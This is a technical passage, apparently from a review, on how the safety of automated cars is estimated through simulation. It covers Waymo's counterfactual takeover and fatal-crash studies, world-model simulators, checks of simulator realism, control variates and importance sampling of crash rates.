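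Engineers also risk testing software on the cases that shaped it. If they fix a fault and then replay the drive that exposed it, a clean result shows only that the fix works on that drive. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, avoided this problem when they estimated what would have happened if Waymo's safety drivers had not taken over. They used the software that was in the car at the time, because later releases had benefited from those same takeovers.

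They first simulated the path the car would have taken if the human had not taken over. If that path never overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users, they counted no contact and stopped there. If it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded behaviour with a model of how people avoid collisions, which included a response time and limits on braking and swerving. They counted a contact and estimated the likely injuries only if the two still touched. This works better than most simulation because everything up to the takeover is real and the model has to predict only a few seconds.

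More than 99.9 percent of takeovers would have ended without contact even if the operator had not stepped in. In 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them driven in 2019 with an operator aboard, Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts, and simulation added 27 that operators had prevented. Simulation therefore accounted for more than half of the total, including five of the eight crashes serious enough to set off an airbag. It also showed a kind of crash that had not happened on the road. Four times, another driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was signalling and slowing for a right turn. The operator took over each time, and each time the simulated car turned and the two collided.

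Some of the results depend heavily on assumptions about the other driver. One night a car came towards the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane. In simulation the Waymo vehicle stopped completely, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues had assumed that this driver would do nothing to avoid the crash, because he seemed impaired or exhausted. If they had assumed that he would swerve, the simulation might not have produced a crash.

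Waymo used these estimates to assess how its system would perform if released without an operator. It wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that neither simulation nor driving alone gave enough information to decide on such a release. The method also depends on an operator taking over, so it can't be applied to cars that already drive without one.

### Waymo's study of fatal crashes in Chandler

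Crashes between human drivers are a third source of cases, and these cases are far more severe. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They obtained usable records for 92 and dropped one of those because the road had changed too much. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing who would use the results or why.

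Each crash had an initiator, who made the first surprising move, and usually a responder, who had to react to it. If a driver turns left across oncoming traffic, that driver is the initiator and the oncoming driver the responder, whoever is legally at fault. The researchers replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's system. They excluded people a Waymo car could not replace, such as motorcyclists, pedestrians and lorry drivers, and crashes on roads with limits above 45 mph or without a suitable map. That left 72 crashes, with 52 initiators and 39 responders to replace.

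The researchers calculated where the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted, and shifted the Waymo car's starting point so that it would arrive there at the same moment as the other vehicle. Without this adjustment, if the human driver had been speeding by 20 mph, a system that keeps to the limit would reach the junction late and miss the crash only because it was slower. They started the Waymo car far enough back that the other vehicle was still out of sensor range. The simulated other party took no avoiding action, even if the real one had. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result, although the repeats barely differed.

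The breakdown by type of crash was as follows. The number of initiators at intersections follows from the other figures.

| Type of crash | Initiators replaced, all crashes avoided | Responders replaced | Outcome for responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 | 21 | 17 avoided, 4 less severe |
| Pedestrian | 6 | 10 | 10 avoided |
| Single vehicle | 6 | none | none |
| Rear-end | 2 | 3 | 3 unchanged |
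| Cyclist | 1 | 3 | 3 avoided |
| Head-on | 1 | 2 | 2 avoided |
| All | 52 | 39 | 32 avoided, 4 less severe, 3 unchanged |

As the initiator, the system avoided every crash without hard braking or swerving, by stopping at red lights, waiting for a gap before turning and staying in its lane. A system designed to stop at red lights was always likely to avoid a crash caused by running one, which makes the result less impressive.

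The responder results are more informative. Of the 32 crashes the system avoided, 20 needed no emergency manoeuvre, often because it had slowed down early. The four crashes that became less severe all involved a vehicle turning left across the Waymo car's path at the last moment. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11 to 0.7 percent. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48 to 37 percent.

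In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. It was waiting at a red light in one, pulling away as the light turned green in another and driving at a steady speed in the third. The system behaved much as the human had and could have done little to avoid being hit.

Several features of the study favoured the system. Police files rarely record the surrounding traffic, so the simulation may leave out a queue of cars that blocked the human's view. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level, never below it. The set also contained only fatal crashes, so every responder in it had failed to prevent a death. Some may have been distracted or drunk, and almost any other driver would have done better on average.

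A follow-up study of crashes from the same set addressed that last point by adding NIEON, Waymo's attentive reference driver, which prevented most of the crashes it faced. A careful human could therefore have achieved much of the benefit found in 2021. The road record is a more direct test, and Waymo's cars have since had far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. This agrees with the direction of the 2021 results, although it comes from later software in more cities. The road record also includes any crashes the system caused through errors human drivers don't make, which a set of human crashes could not reveal.

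### Scenes that no camera recorded

Replaying recorded tracks is enough to test the part of the software that plans a path. Testing the whole system also requires camera images and lidar returns, and if the test car moves two metres to the left of its recorded path, the recording has no camera images from that position.

One solution is to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions. In Gaussian splatting, a program fits a very large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs to the recorded images until it can reproduce them, then renders the blobs from a new position. The images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. Li and colleagues added a neural network that repairs them, and one driving model completed 42 percent of its route with the repairs but 10 percent without them. They also marked each moment as trustworthy only if the car was within two or three metres of the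 recorded path, depending on the model, and pointing within 10 degrees of the recorded direction. Of the crashes that were the test car's fault, only 64 percent happened at trustworthy moments, and the rest might have been due to bad images.

Small differences in rendering can change test results even when the movements are identical. *RECAST* (2026) describes tests in which another car cut in front of a driving model, drove towards it or stood facing it. The same model's results changed with the method used to draw that car.

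Generative world models are neural networks, trained on huge amounts of video, that produce the next images from the previous ones and the car's latest action. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that the chipmaker trained further on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. An engineer supplies a first image, a text description of the weather and light, and a map with lanes and with boxes for the road users. The driving model chooses a path, the simulator moves the boxes, and the network generates the camera images, about half a second at a time. Engineers can show a recorded street in snow, at night or with a vehicle in a different place. They can also paint an unusual object into the first image. NVIDIA trained a version with some boxes missing so that such objects would move plausibly without a box.

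The network draws the traffic, but the traffic's movements still come from recordings or a separate traffic model, so better images do not solve the problem of the car that fails to brake. Another limitation is that the driving model can change its plan only every 533 milliseconds. A car at 34 mph travels 8 metres in that time, which is a long way in an emergency. The images also become less realistic during a run. NVIDIA's measure of their difference from real video rose from 96 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268 in the last five.

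NVIDIA compared the network with its own reconstruction software on 501 scenes. Four driving models had the same ranking in both by total collisions and departures from the road. But NVIDIA counted these incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path, and agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with real driving. Farther from the path, the reconstructed video became much less realistic, while the generated video degraded less but took more computation.

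Waymo (2026) announced its own world model in February, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. It produces lidar data as well as camera images, and engineers can control it through driving actions, the layout of the scene or plain language. They can replay a drive in which the car gave way and ask whether it could safely have gone first. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have picked up. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road, but the announcement includes no measurements of accuracy.

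A generated test also needs checking before it counts as evidence. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, point out that a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only vehicles, and that a generated crash may result from an error in the generator. In their main experiment, 304 of 360 requested runs produced all the evidence they needed. The same request can also produce a different scene for each system under test, because the scene responds to the car. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes how the difficulty grows as a run continues, because the driving model acts on generated images while the world model builds on its own earlier output.

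### What the recordings leave out

A fleet's logs contain only situations its cars have encountered, so replaying them cannot make up for a lack of driving on icy roads. Records of takeovers are even more limited, because they include only the dangers that an operator noticed in time to take over.

Crash databases have a different gap, because they record only human failures. The Chandler files include many drivers who ran red lights or drifted out of their lanes, but no mistakes that only a machine would make. Scanlon and colleagues add that driverless cars may lead to new kinds of crash if other drivers misread their intentions or behave differently around them.

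Other people's recordings can fill some of the gaps. *Dash2Sim* (2026) describes how to build closed-loop tests from ordinary dashcam videos of roadworks, using a public map instead of a developer's own. World models go further. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that the company's new model can explore situations its fleet never observed. But someone has to think of a situation, such as an encounter with an elephant, before requesting it, and how the simulated elephant behaves depends on the videos the model learned from.

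## How is a simulator shown to match the road?

If a simulator is more forgiving than reality, a car that would crash on the road can pass its tests. If it is faulty or too harsh, engineers spend time fixing failures that would never happen. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these errors false confidence and false alarms. It reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality, known as the reality gap. About 94 percent of the studies included some kind of check. The checks covered sensor data in 107 studies, the driving system's movements in 96 and vehicle physics in 37. Only 34 studies reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and three covered all four areas.

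### Sensors, vehicles and other road users

To check a simulated camera, engineers can film a real scene, rebuild it in the simulator and run the same detection software on both sets of images. If the software finds a pedestrian at 60 metres in the simulated images but only at 40 in the real ones, the simulator makes the task too easy. For bad weather, some researchers put real sensors in chambers with artificial rain, fog or spray to get measurements that a simulated sensor has to match. Many studies also score how closely simulated images resemble real ones, but this is a weaker check because more realistic images may not change how the car drives.

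Vehicle dynamics are easier to check because a car responds to the same command in much the same way each time. Engineers send identical steering and braking commands to the real car and its model, then compare acceleration, turning and path. Small errors can still matter. In the cut-in described earlier, a driver closing at 8.3 metres per second needs 16.5 metres to avoid a crash. A 17-metre gap is just enough, but another tenth of a second of delay adds 0.8 metres to the distance he needs, and he crashes. A simulator that left out that much brake delay would show the car avoiding a crash that would happen on the track.

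Other road users are the hardest part to match, because a real encounter with a stranger can't be repeated. Researchers have to compare simulated and real traffic using statistics on how fast people drive, how much room they leave, how often they give way and how often they crash.

To find out which differences matter most, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matched tests with a small model car on indoor tracks. They used two driving systems and four set-ups:

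| Set-up | What the driving system received | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated images or depth data | A simulated car |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated images or depth data | The real car, with its position copied into the simulator |
| Mixed reality | Real sensor data with virtual obstacles added | The real car |
| Real world | Real sensor data | The real car, among real obstacles |

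Runs in pure simulation varied less than real runs. Putting the real car in the loop made the movement more realistic, but sensor input had the largest effect on driving, and mixed reality reproduced the real failures best. This suggests that developers should put more effort into sensor simulation than into vehicle physics. However, the car was toy-sized and avoided stationary obstacles indoors, so the experiment provides little evidence about motorway braking and none about how other drivers behave.

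### Why realistic traffic can give the wrong crash rate

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, two seconds apart, and the front one brakes. If both brake equally hard, they collide only if the second driver takes more than two seconds to react. Suppose also that real reaction times follow a bell curve with an average of 1 second and a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds. Two seconds is then four standard deviations above the average, and about 32 drivers in a million are that slow.

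Now suppose the simulated drivers have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.20 seconds. Two seconds is then five standard deviations above the average, and only 0.29 drivers in a million are that slow. The simulated traffic would look normal to an observer, but its crash rate would be too low by a factor of 110. Even with a standard deviation of 0.23 seconds, the rate would be too low by a factor of more than four.

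A few hundred measured reactions would be enough to tell 0.25 from 0.23, but not to show whether the bell curve is the right shape two seconds out, where only one reaction in 32,000 falls. Real drivers sometimes look at their phones, so the true curve probably has a longer tail. Errors in the gaps between cars have the same effect, because crashes come from the rare combination of a short gap and a slow reaction.

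### The Ann Arbor roundabout

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, tried to build a traffic model that reproduces these rare events accurately. They chose a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with the fourth-highest crash rate in the state. Roadside sensors recorded the position and heading of every vehicle 2.5 times a second, and the researchers also had crash videos and police reports.

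Their model, NeuralNDE, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and treats each vehicle much as a language model treats a word. It takes the last two seconds of movement for up to 32 vehicles and predicts where each will go next, with a measure of uncertainty. The simulation draws each vehicle's next position at random from that prediction, advances all the vehicles by 0.4 seconds and repeats. During training, a second network learned to tell simulated paths from real ones, and the researchers trained NeuralNDE to produce paths that the second network could not tell from real ones. This helped stop small errors from building up until cars left the road.

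The resulting traffic looked normal but could crash far too often, because the recordings contained too few dangerous moments to learn from. The researchers therefore added a safety network that steps in when two vehicles are about to overlap and pushes them apart, as if by a repulsive force. With some probability p, the simulation skips this correction and lets the crash happen. They set p by running the simulation, comparing its crash rate with the real one and rescaling:

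new p = old p × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate)

They repeated this until the rates agreed, then adjusted p separately for each type of crash to match the real mix of crash types. The comparison below uses about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic for the crash figures and 100 hours for the other figures.

| Statistic | Result | Where the match came from |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | 1.25 per 10,000 km, against 1.21 in reality | Tuned to the real rate |
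| Types of crash | Close to police reports for 2016 to 2020 | Tuned to the real mix |
| Severity of crashes | Close to the same reports | Not tuned directly |
| Near misses | Close to the roadside recordings | Learned from the recordings |
| Speeds, gaps and giving way | Close to the roadside recordings | Learned from the recordings |

The crash rate is the most striking match but the least informative, because the researchers adjusted the model until it matched. Crash severity is a better test, because they calculated it from the change in each vehicle's speed on impact, which they had not tuned, although the mix of crash types also affects it. The near misses suggest that the model gets vehicles into danger about as often as real drivers do. Yan and colleagues also compared three simulated crashes with videos of real ones, in which a driver failed to give way, strayed into another lane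 or ran into a stopped car. The pairs look alike, but three examples cannot show that the model gets the causes of crashes right in general.

Applying the method elsewhere requires local recordings and enough local crashes to tune against, and a quiet junction may have had too few. The researchers connected a roundabout and a four-way stop into a small network, but they used another traffic simulator, SUMO, in place of real data. Their test shows that the pieces can work together, but not that a simulated city would match a real one.

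Yan and colleagues add that people may drive differently around automated vehicles. The model's behaviour comes entirely from people interacting with other people, and a driver who expects a robotaxi to stop might pull out in front of it more readily. The tuning has the same weakness, because the values of p fit crashes between human drivers, and the tester has to assume they still hold when an automated car replaces one of those drivers. Only records of that car in traffic could confirm this, and few or none exist before a launch.

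### Running the same test twice

In paired testing, engineers run the same concrete scenarios on a track and in simulation and compare the results for each scenario. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for published paired-test benchmarks that list every combination of pass and fail, because an overall agreement rate can hide the errors that matter. If a car passes 95 of 100 scenarios both on the track and in simulation, but passes the other five only in simulation, the two methods agree 95 percent of the time even though the simulator missed every failure.

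Pairs can also correct a much larger set of simulated tests, using a statistical method called control variates. Let F be a measurement on the track, such as the smallest gap to the other car, and G the same measurement in the simulated copy of that test. There are n pairs and k further simulated tests. The corrected estimate of the average real result is

F̄ + β(Ḡₖ − Ḡₙ)

Here F̄ is the average of the n track results, Ḡₙ the average of their simulated copies and Ḡₖ the average of the k further simulations. The best value of β is

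β = [k / (k + n)] × Cov(F, G) / Var(G)

where Cov(F, G) is the covariance, which measures how far the two results rise and fall together, and Var is the variance. With that value, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(F) / n] × [1 − ρ²k / (k + n)]

where ρ is the correlation between track and simulation.

Suppose 20 cut-ins have an average smallest gap of 6 metres on the track and 7 metres in simulation, and another 2,000 simulated cut-ins average 8 metres. The simulator overstates the gap by a metre in the paired tests, and the larger sample shows that those 20 cut-ins were harder than usual. If the standard deviation is 3 metres on the track and 2.7 in simulation, and the correlation is 0.9, β is 0.99 and the corrected estimate is 7 metres. Its standard error is 0.3 metres, compared with 0.67 for the track tests alone, so the 20 tests combined with simulation are as precise as about 100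 track tests alone. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be only as precise as 27. Running more simulations would hardly help, because the correlation limits the gain.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried the method at NVIDIA in *Sim2Val*, using drives on real roads instead of track tests. They reconstructed 138 recorded drives through intersections in a simulator, ran the same driving software in each and added 781 simulated scenes. This reduced the variance of the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle by 83 percent. Matching that precision with real driving alone would have taken 807 drives. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, higher than most track tests could be expected to reach, because the simulator had rebuilt each scene from the recording of the drive it was compared with.

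The same researchers had much less success with a four-legged robot. The correlation between its simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and adding 400 simulated runs to 200 pairs reduced the variance by less than half a percent. They then trained a small network on some of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But this left fewer pairs for the estimate, and the net reduction in variance was only about 6 percent.

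Control variates are less useful for crashes because the method estimates averages. If none of the 20 track tests ends in a crash, F is zero in every test and β is therefore zero, so the simulated crashes have no effect on the estimate. In another of Luo and colleagues' experiments, which used open-loop simulation to predict closed-loop results, the correlation for how often the car came within one second of a collision was only about 0.43. Engineers can use control variates to correct average gaps, but they would still have to assume how those gaps relate to crashes.

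The correction is also known only for conditions that the pairs cover. Twenty cut-ins on a dry track in daylight don't show how large the simulator's errors are in heavy rain, or when a child steps out from behind a van. The formula assumes that the pairs and the extra simulations are drawn at random from the conditions the car will meet, but Luo and colleagues concede that test teams tend to collect the interesting cases. Nobody wants to stage most dangerous scenarios with a real car, so pairs are scarcest where the simulator's errors would do the most harm.

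### Checking a generated world

Engineers often use a generative world model to produce a scene because no recording of it exists, so they have no real data to compare the scene with. The model can also add a hazard that wasn't requested or omit the requested one.

WM-Cov, a method Cui and colleagues developed for checking such tests, separates what the tester requested, what the simulation produced and what counts as valid evidence. They first applied it to 1,219 dangerous-looking events from TeraSim, a generative traffic simulator. They judged 230 to be valid failures of the driving system and 299 to be valid dangerous situations. The other 690, or 57 percent, were artefacts of the simulation, such as an emergency stop caused by two pieces of the map not connecting. There were also 230 collisions, so the artefacts were apparently all among the 989 cases of hard braking. A developer who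 counted every hard stop as a failure would have greatly overcounted the system's failures.

A tester who wants variety is especially likely to collect artefacts, because a broken simulation produces unusual events. When Cui and colleagues picked 100 events solely for variety, they got 58 artefacts and 17 valid failures. Picking only the riskiest events gave 100 valid failures but little variety. Their own method, which balances variety against risk and realism, gave 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with nearly as much variety as the first approach. That result depends on their labels, because the method is designed to avoid events they had marked as artefacts.

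The main experiment used a world model that generates camera images, and longer runs were less reliable. The world model produced complete evidence in 174 of 180 attempts at 5 seconds and in 130 of 180 at 7.5 seconds. In one group of 15 longer runs, the simulator left partial records but the driving model never responded. A careless analyst might have counted those runs as 15 drives without a crash.

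The labels are uncertain. When Cui and colleagues checked 141 of them, the two sets of labels agreed in only 41 percent of cases. Most of the disagreement was about which failures were duplicates, and the two sets agreed on which events were artefacts. Their method can remove invented hazards and detect when a requested one is missing, but it does not compare how often anything happens in simulation with how often it happens in real traffic.

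### How much realism is enough?

How to show that a simulator matches the road depends on what its results will be used for. A simulator that overstates the safety of two releases by the same amount may still rank them correctly, but the same error would ruin an estimate of how often either one crashes. In the 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that researchers first name the decision the simulator will inform, then measure how often its errors would change that decision.

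*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar view among nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries. They said that whether a simulator is good enough depends on its purpose, since one that is adequate for testing planning may be useless for testing perception. They found perception especially hard to simulate because of shadows, lighting and reflections, and said that even Gaussian splatting has trouble with materials and with objects that change shape. One warned that dangerous scenarios created by AI or by automated search can be unlike anything in real traffic. None described an established way to decide when a set of scenarios is realistic enough.

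Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine interviewees through their own contacts and relied on what they said without inspecting their tests, so the study can't show how common these problems are. One engineer described a problem that better simulated images and traffic would not fix. He said a driving model can behave differently after his company compresses it to run on the car's own computer, so his team has to run the simulations again with the compressed version.

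## How can a crash rate be estimated from a few thousand simulated encounters?

If a simulator reproduces real traffic accurately, crashes are as rare in it as on the road, so engineers have to simulate about as many harmless encounters as they would have to drive. Importance sampling avoids most of that work by testing dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then correcting the estimated crash rate to account for this. Researchers had already used it to study rare failures in insurance, finance and telecommunications. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) applied it to automated cars in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, using an automatic search to find the most useful tests.

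### The cost of waiting for crashes

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate in simulation is crude Monte Carlo. Engineers draw encounters at random from the naturalistic distribution, which describes how often each traffic behaviour occurs in ordinary driving. They run the driving system through each encounter and divide the number of crashes by the number of runs.

Let γ be the true probability of a crash in one encounter. After n runs, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(γ(1 − γ)/n). Its relative half-width is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate. To keep that below a chosen value β, engineers need

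n ≥ (z²/β²) × (1 − γ)/γ

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For plus or minus 20 percent, z²/β² is 96, and since γ is tiny, n is very nearly 96/γ. In other words, the engineers have to wait for about 96 crashes, just as Kalra and Paddock's fleet had to wait for about 96 deaths.

Suppose a single number, severity, describes how dangerous each cut-in is. Severity follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance of exceeding any value x is e^(−x), and each extra point makes a cut-in 2.7 times rarer. The car under test crashes only when severity exceeds 14. The crash probability is then e^(−14), or 8.3 in 10 million, and crude Monte Carlo needs about 115 million runs to estimate it. At a minute per run, one computer would take 220 years.

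### Weighting each crash

Suppose a certain kind of cut-in makes up one in 1,000 real cut-ins, but engineers make it one in ten of their tests. It then appears 100 times as often as it does on the road, so each crash it produces should count as a hundredth of a crash. This weight is called the likelihood ratio, the natural probability of a case divided by its probability in the test.

To put this in general terms, let f(x) be the naturalistic distribution of encounters and f\*(x) the distribution that the engineers actually draw from. Let I(x) be 1 if encounter x ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. Then

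γ = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/f\*(x)] f\*(x) dx

Multiplying and dividing by f\* changes nothing, but the last expression is an average over encounters drawn from f\*. Writing L(x) for the likelihood ratio f(x)/f\*(x), the estimate from n tests is

γ̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) L(xᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions it averages out at γ. That holds for any test distribution that gives some chance to every naturally possible encounter in which the car would crash. The choice of distribution does affect how much the estimate varies from one repetition to the next:

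Var(γ̂) = (1/n) × [E\*(I L²) − γ²]

Here E\* is the average under the test distribution. The number of tests required is therefore

n ≥ (z²/β²) × [E\*(I L²)/γ² − 1]

In the example, engineers might draw severities from an exponential distribution with mean 14 instead of 1. About 37 percent of the runs then end in a crash. Each crash has weight 14e^(−13x/14), so a crash at severity 14 counts as about one 32,000th of a crash and one at severity 20 as about one eight-millionth. The ratio E\*(I L²)/γ² is 19.7, so the estimate needs 96 × (19.7 − 1), or about 1,800, tests. Crude Monte Carlo needs 64,000 times as many. About 660 of the 1,800 tests end in a crash, many more than 96, because crashes with unequal weights give a less precise total than the same number with equal weights.

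### Finding a good test distribution

The saving depends on how far the engineers shift the distribution. These are the results for the same example, still at plus or minus 20 percent and 95 percent confidence:

| Mean severity in the tests | Crashes per 1,000 runs | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary traffic) | 0.0008 | 115 million |
| 2 | 0.9 | 140,000 |
| 5 | 61 | 4,300 |
| 14 | 368 | 1,800 |
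| 50 | 756 | 3,100 |
| 500 | 972 | 25,000 |

With a mean of 500, nearly every run ends in a crash, but most of those crashes are so extreme that they would almost never happen in traffic. Their weights are close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the estimate.

In theory, the perfect sampling distribution would give each encounter x that ends in a crash the probability f(x)/γ, and every other encounter zero. Every run would then end in a crash with a weight of exactly γ, so a single run would give the right answer. But to build this distribution, engineers would already need to know γ, the number they are trying to estimate, and which encounters end in a crash. It is still a useful target because it shows that the best tests contain only crashes, in their natural proportions.

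The cross-entropy method approaches this target in steps. Engineers choose a family of distributions that they can adjust, such as exponentials with different means. They then look for the member closest to the perfect distribution, measuring the difference between the two with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The unknown γ drops out of that calculation, and for exponentials the answer is simple:

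new mean = Σ I(xᵢ) L(xᵢ) xᵢ / Σ I(xᵢ) L(xᵢ)

The engineers set the mean of an exponential distribution to the weighted average severity of the crashes in the latest batch of tests. They draw the next batch from that distribution and repeat the process until the mean settles.

The search is hard to start because a first batch of 1,000 ordinary cut-ins would almost certainly contain no crashes. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, avoided this problem by starting with a milder event and tightening the definition towards a crash in stages. In the example, engineers could first look for any severity above 4. About 18 of 1,000 ordinary cut-ins would qualify, with an average severity of about 5. A second batch drawn with a mean severity of 5 would contain about 61 crashes, and their weighted average severity would be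 close to 15. A test mean of 15 needs 1,800 runs, the same as a mean of 14, so the search would be finished after two batches.

Real searches take more runs. Huang and colleagues estimated a crash probability of 7.4 in 10 million lane changes. At 80 percent confidence, crude Monte Carlo would have needed 55 million runs, compared with 7,840 for their best test distribution. But finding that distribution had taken 24,000 runs. Counting the search, the reduction falls from a factor of 7,000 to about 1,700, which is still large. The search must also be repeated if a new software release fails in different situations.

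A distribution that suits one kind of event can also be a poor choice for another. If engineers used the mean-14 tests to estimate how often severity exceeds 1, which happens in 37 percent of ordinary cut-ins, they would need about 650 runs, compared with 165 for crude Monte Carlo.

### The 2016 lane-change study

Zhao and colleagues used data from Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a project that recorded everyday driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Ninety-eight of its cars carried a camera system that measured the distance to other vehicles, and these cars recorded 403,581 cases of another vehicle moving into the lane ahead. The researchers kept the 173,692 in which the gap was closing, because those can lead directly to a rear-end collision.

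They described each lane change with three variables: the speed of the vehicle cutting in, the gap when it crossed the lane marking, and the time to collision. Small gaps and short times are the most dangerous, so they used one divided by each, which makes the highest values the most dangerous, as in the severity example. They fitted a Pareto distribution to one divided by the gap, and an exponential distribution to one divided by the time, with a different mean for each speed. They used the recorded distribution of speeds directly.

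The car under test was a simple model with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set time gap behind the vehicle ahead, and automatic emergency braking. The researchers based the braking on tests of a 2011 Volvo V60 but warned that it might not represent the real system well. They counted a conflict when the distance between the vehicles fell below 30 feet (9 metres) and a crash when it reached zero. They used a formula to estimate the chance of moderate to fatal injury from the difference in speed at impact.

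| Event | Ordinary driving needed (miles) | Accelerated driving needed (miles) | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | about 2,800 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | about 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | about 18,600 |

The researchers stopped each test when the half-width of the 80 percent confidence interval fell to 20 percent of the estimate. An interval at that level misses the true value about one time in five. Moving to 95 percent confidence would multiply both mileages by 2.3, leaving the acceleration factors unchanged, and the accelerated crash test would then need about 9,400 miles.

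Much of the gain comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes. The recording cars met one closing lane change every 7.64 miles, while each simulated conflict test covered only about 0.045 miles (73 metres), so skipping the rest reduces the mileage by a factor of 170. Importance sampling cut the number of conflict tests from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16, and the two reductions together give the overall factor of 2,800. If the crash tests were about as short, importance sampling accounted for a factor of roughly 70 in the overall 11,700 for crashes. Crude Monte Carlo can also skip the uneventful miles, so the factors of 16 and 70 are a fairer measure of what importance sampling adds.

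The factors also exclude the runs used in the search. For conflicts, the search took ten rounds of 100 lane changes. Adding those 1,000 runs to the 364 cuts the saving in tests from 16-fold to about fourfold. The search is most worthwhile for events so rare that crude Monte Carlo would need millions of runs.

In the search for conflicts, the best tests had unusually small gaps, because a conflict depends directly on the gap. In the search for crashes, the best tests had unusually short times to collision, which also trigger the emergency braking. An engineer could take these cases to a test track, since they matter most for this particular car.

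Zhao and colleagues checked their estimates by also running the crude simulations, and the two methods converged on the same rates, which is good evidence that the weighting works. Both methods used the same modelled traffic, however, so their agreement does not show whether the model matched real traffic. The result also covers only one type of crash. A crash rate for the whole car would need a similar model for every other type, and an estimate of how often each situation arises.

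### When the tail is wrong

The confidence interval from importance sampling covers only random sampling error in the simulation. It assumes that the naturalistic distribution is exactly right. If the true mean severity in the example is 1.1 rather than 1, the real crash probability is e^(−14/1.1), or 30 in 10 million, which is 3.6 times the estimate. The 1,800 runs would not reveal this, and the engineers would still report 8.3 in 10 million, plus or minus 20 percent. With 100 times as many runs, they would report the same wrong figure, plus or minus 2 percent.

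The crash threshold is 14 times the mean, so a small percentage error in the mean produces a percentage error about 14 times as large in the estimated crash rate. About 400 recorded cut-ins would be enough to estimate the mean to within 10 percent, but the true crash rate could then be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to 3.6 times it. To reduce the error from this source to 20 percent, the engineers would need about 19,000 recordings, ten times the number of simulated tests.

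Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, measured how misleading the usual interval can be. They tried to estimate the chance that a value from a standard bell curve exceeds 5, which is about 2.9 in 10 million. They fitted the curve to a limited sample, estimated the probability by importance sampling, and repeated the whole exercise 10,000 times. The intervals were supposed to contain the true answer 95 percent of the time. This is how often they did:

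| Data points used to fit the curve | Usual interval | Interval that includes fitting error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% |

With 100 data points, the honest interval was 160 times as wide as the usual one and about 46 times as wide as the probability itself, too wide to be useful. With 10,000 points, it was still eight times as wide as the usual one.

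They used bootstrapping to calculate an interval that includes the uncertainty in the fitted curve. They created many data sets that could plausibly have arisen instead of the real one, fitted a new curve to each, and measured how much the crash rate varied. This takes no new simulation, because a new curve changes only f(x), the numerator of each likelihood ratio. In the severity example, engineers who learned that the mean was 1.1 could reweight their existing 1,800 runs and get the new crash rate to within 20 percent.

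For 12,304 recorded lane changes at motorway speed, including the fitting error made the upper limit for the crash rate about 1.5 times that of the usual interval. More simulation narrowed the usual interval, but only more recordings could reduce the fitting error. A developer who must show that the crash rate is below some threshold should therefore use the higher upper limit.

Even that figure assumes that the engineers have chosen the right type of curve. If severity is exponential, the 173,692 lane changes in the 2016 study would determine its mean to within half a percent. But only about eight of them would exceed severity 10, and most likely none would exceed 14, so the crash rate depends on extending the curve past almost all the data. If the real curve fell off more slowly above 10, so that cases beyond that point exceeded it by an average of 1.5 instead of 1, the crash rate would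 be 3.8 times higher. Eight cases are too few to tell the two curves apart.

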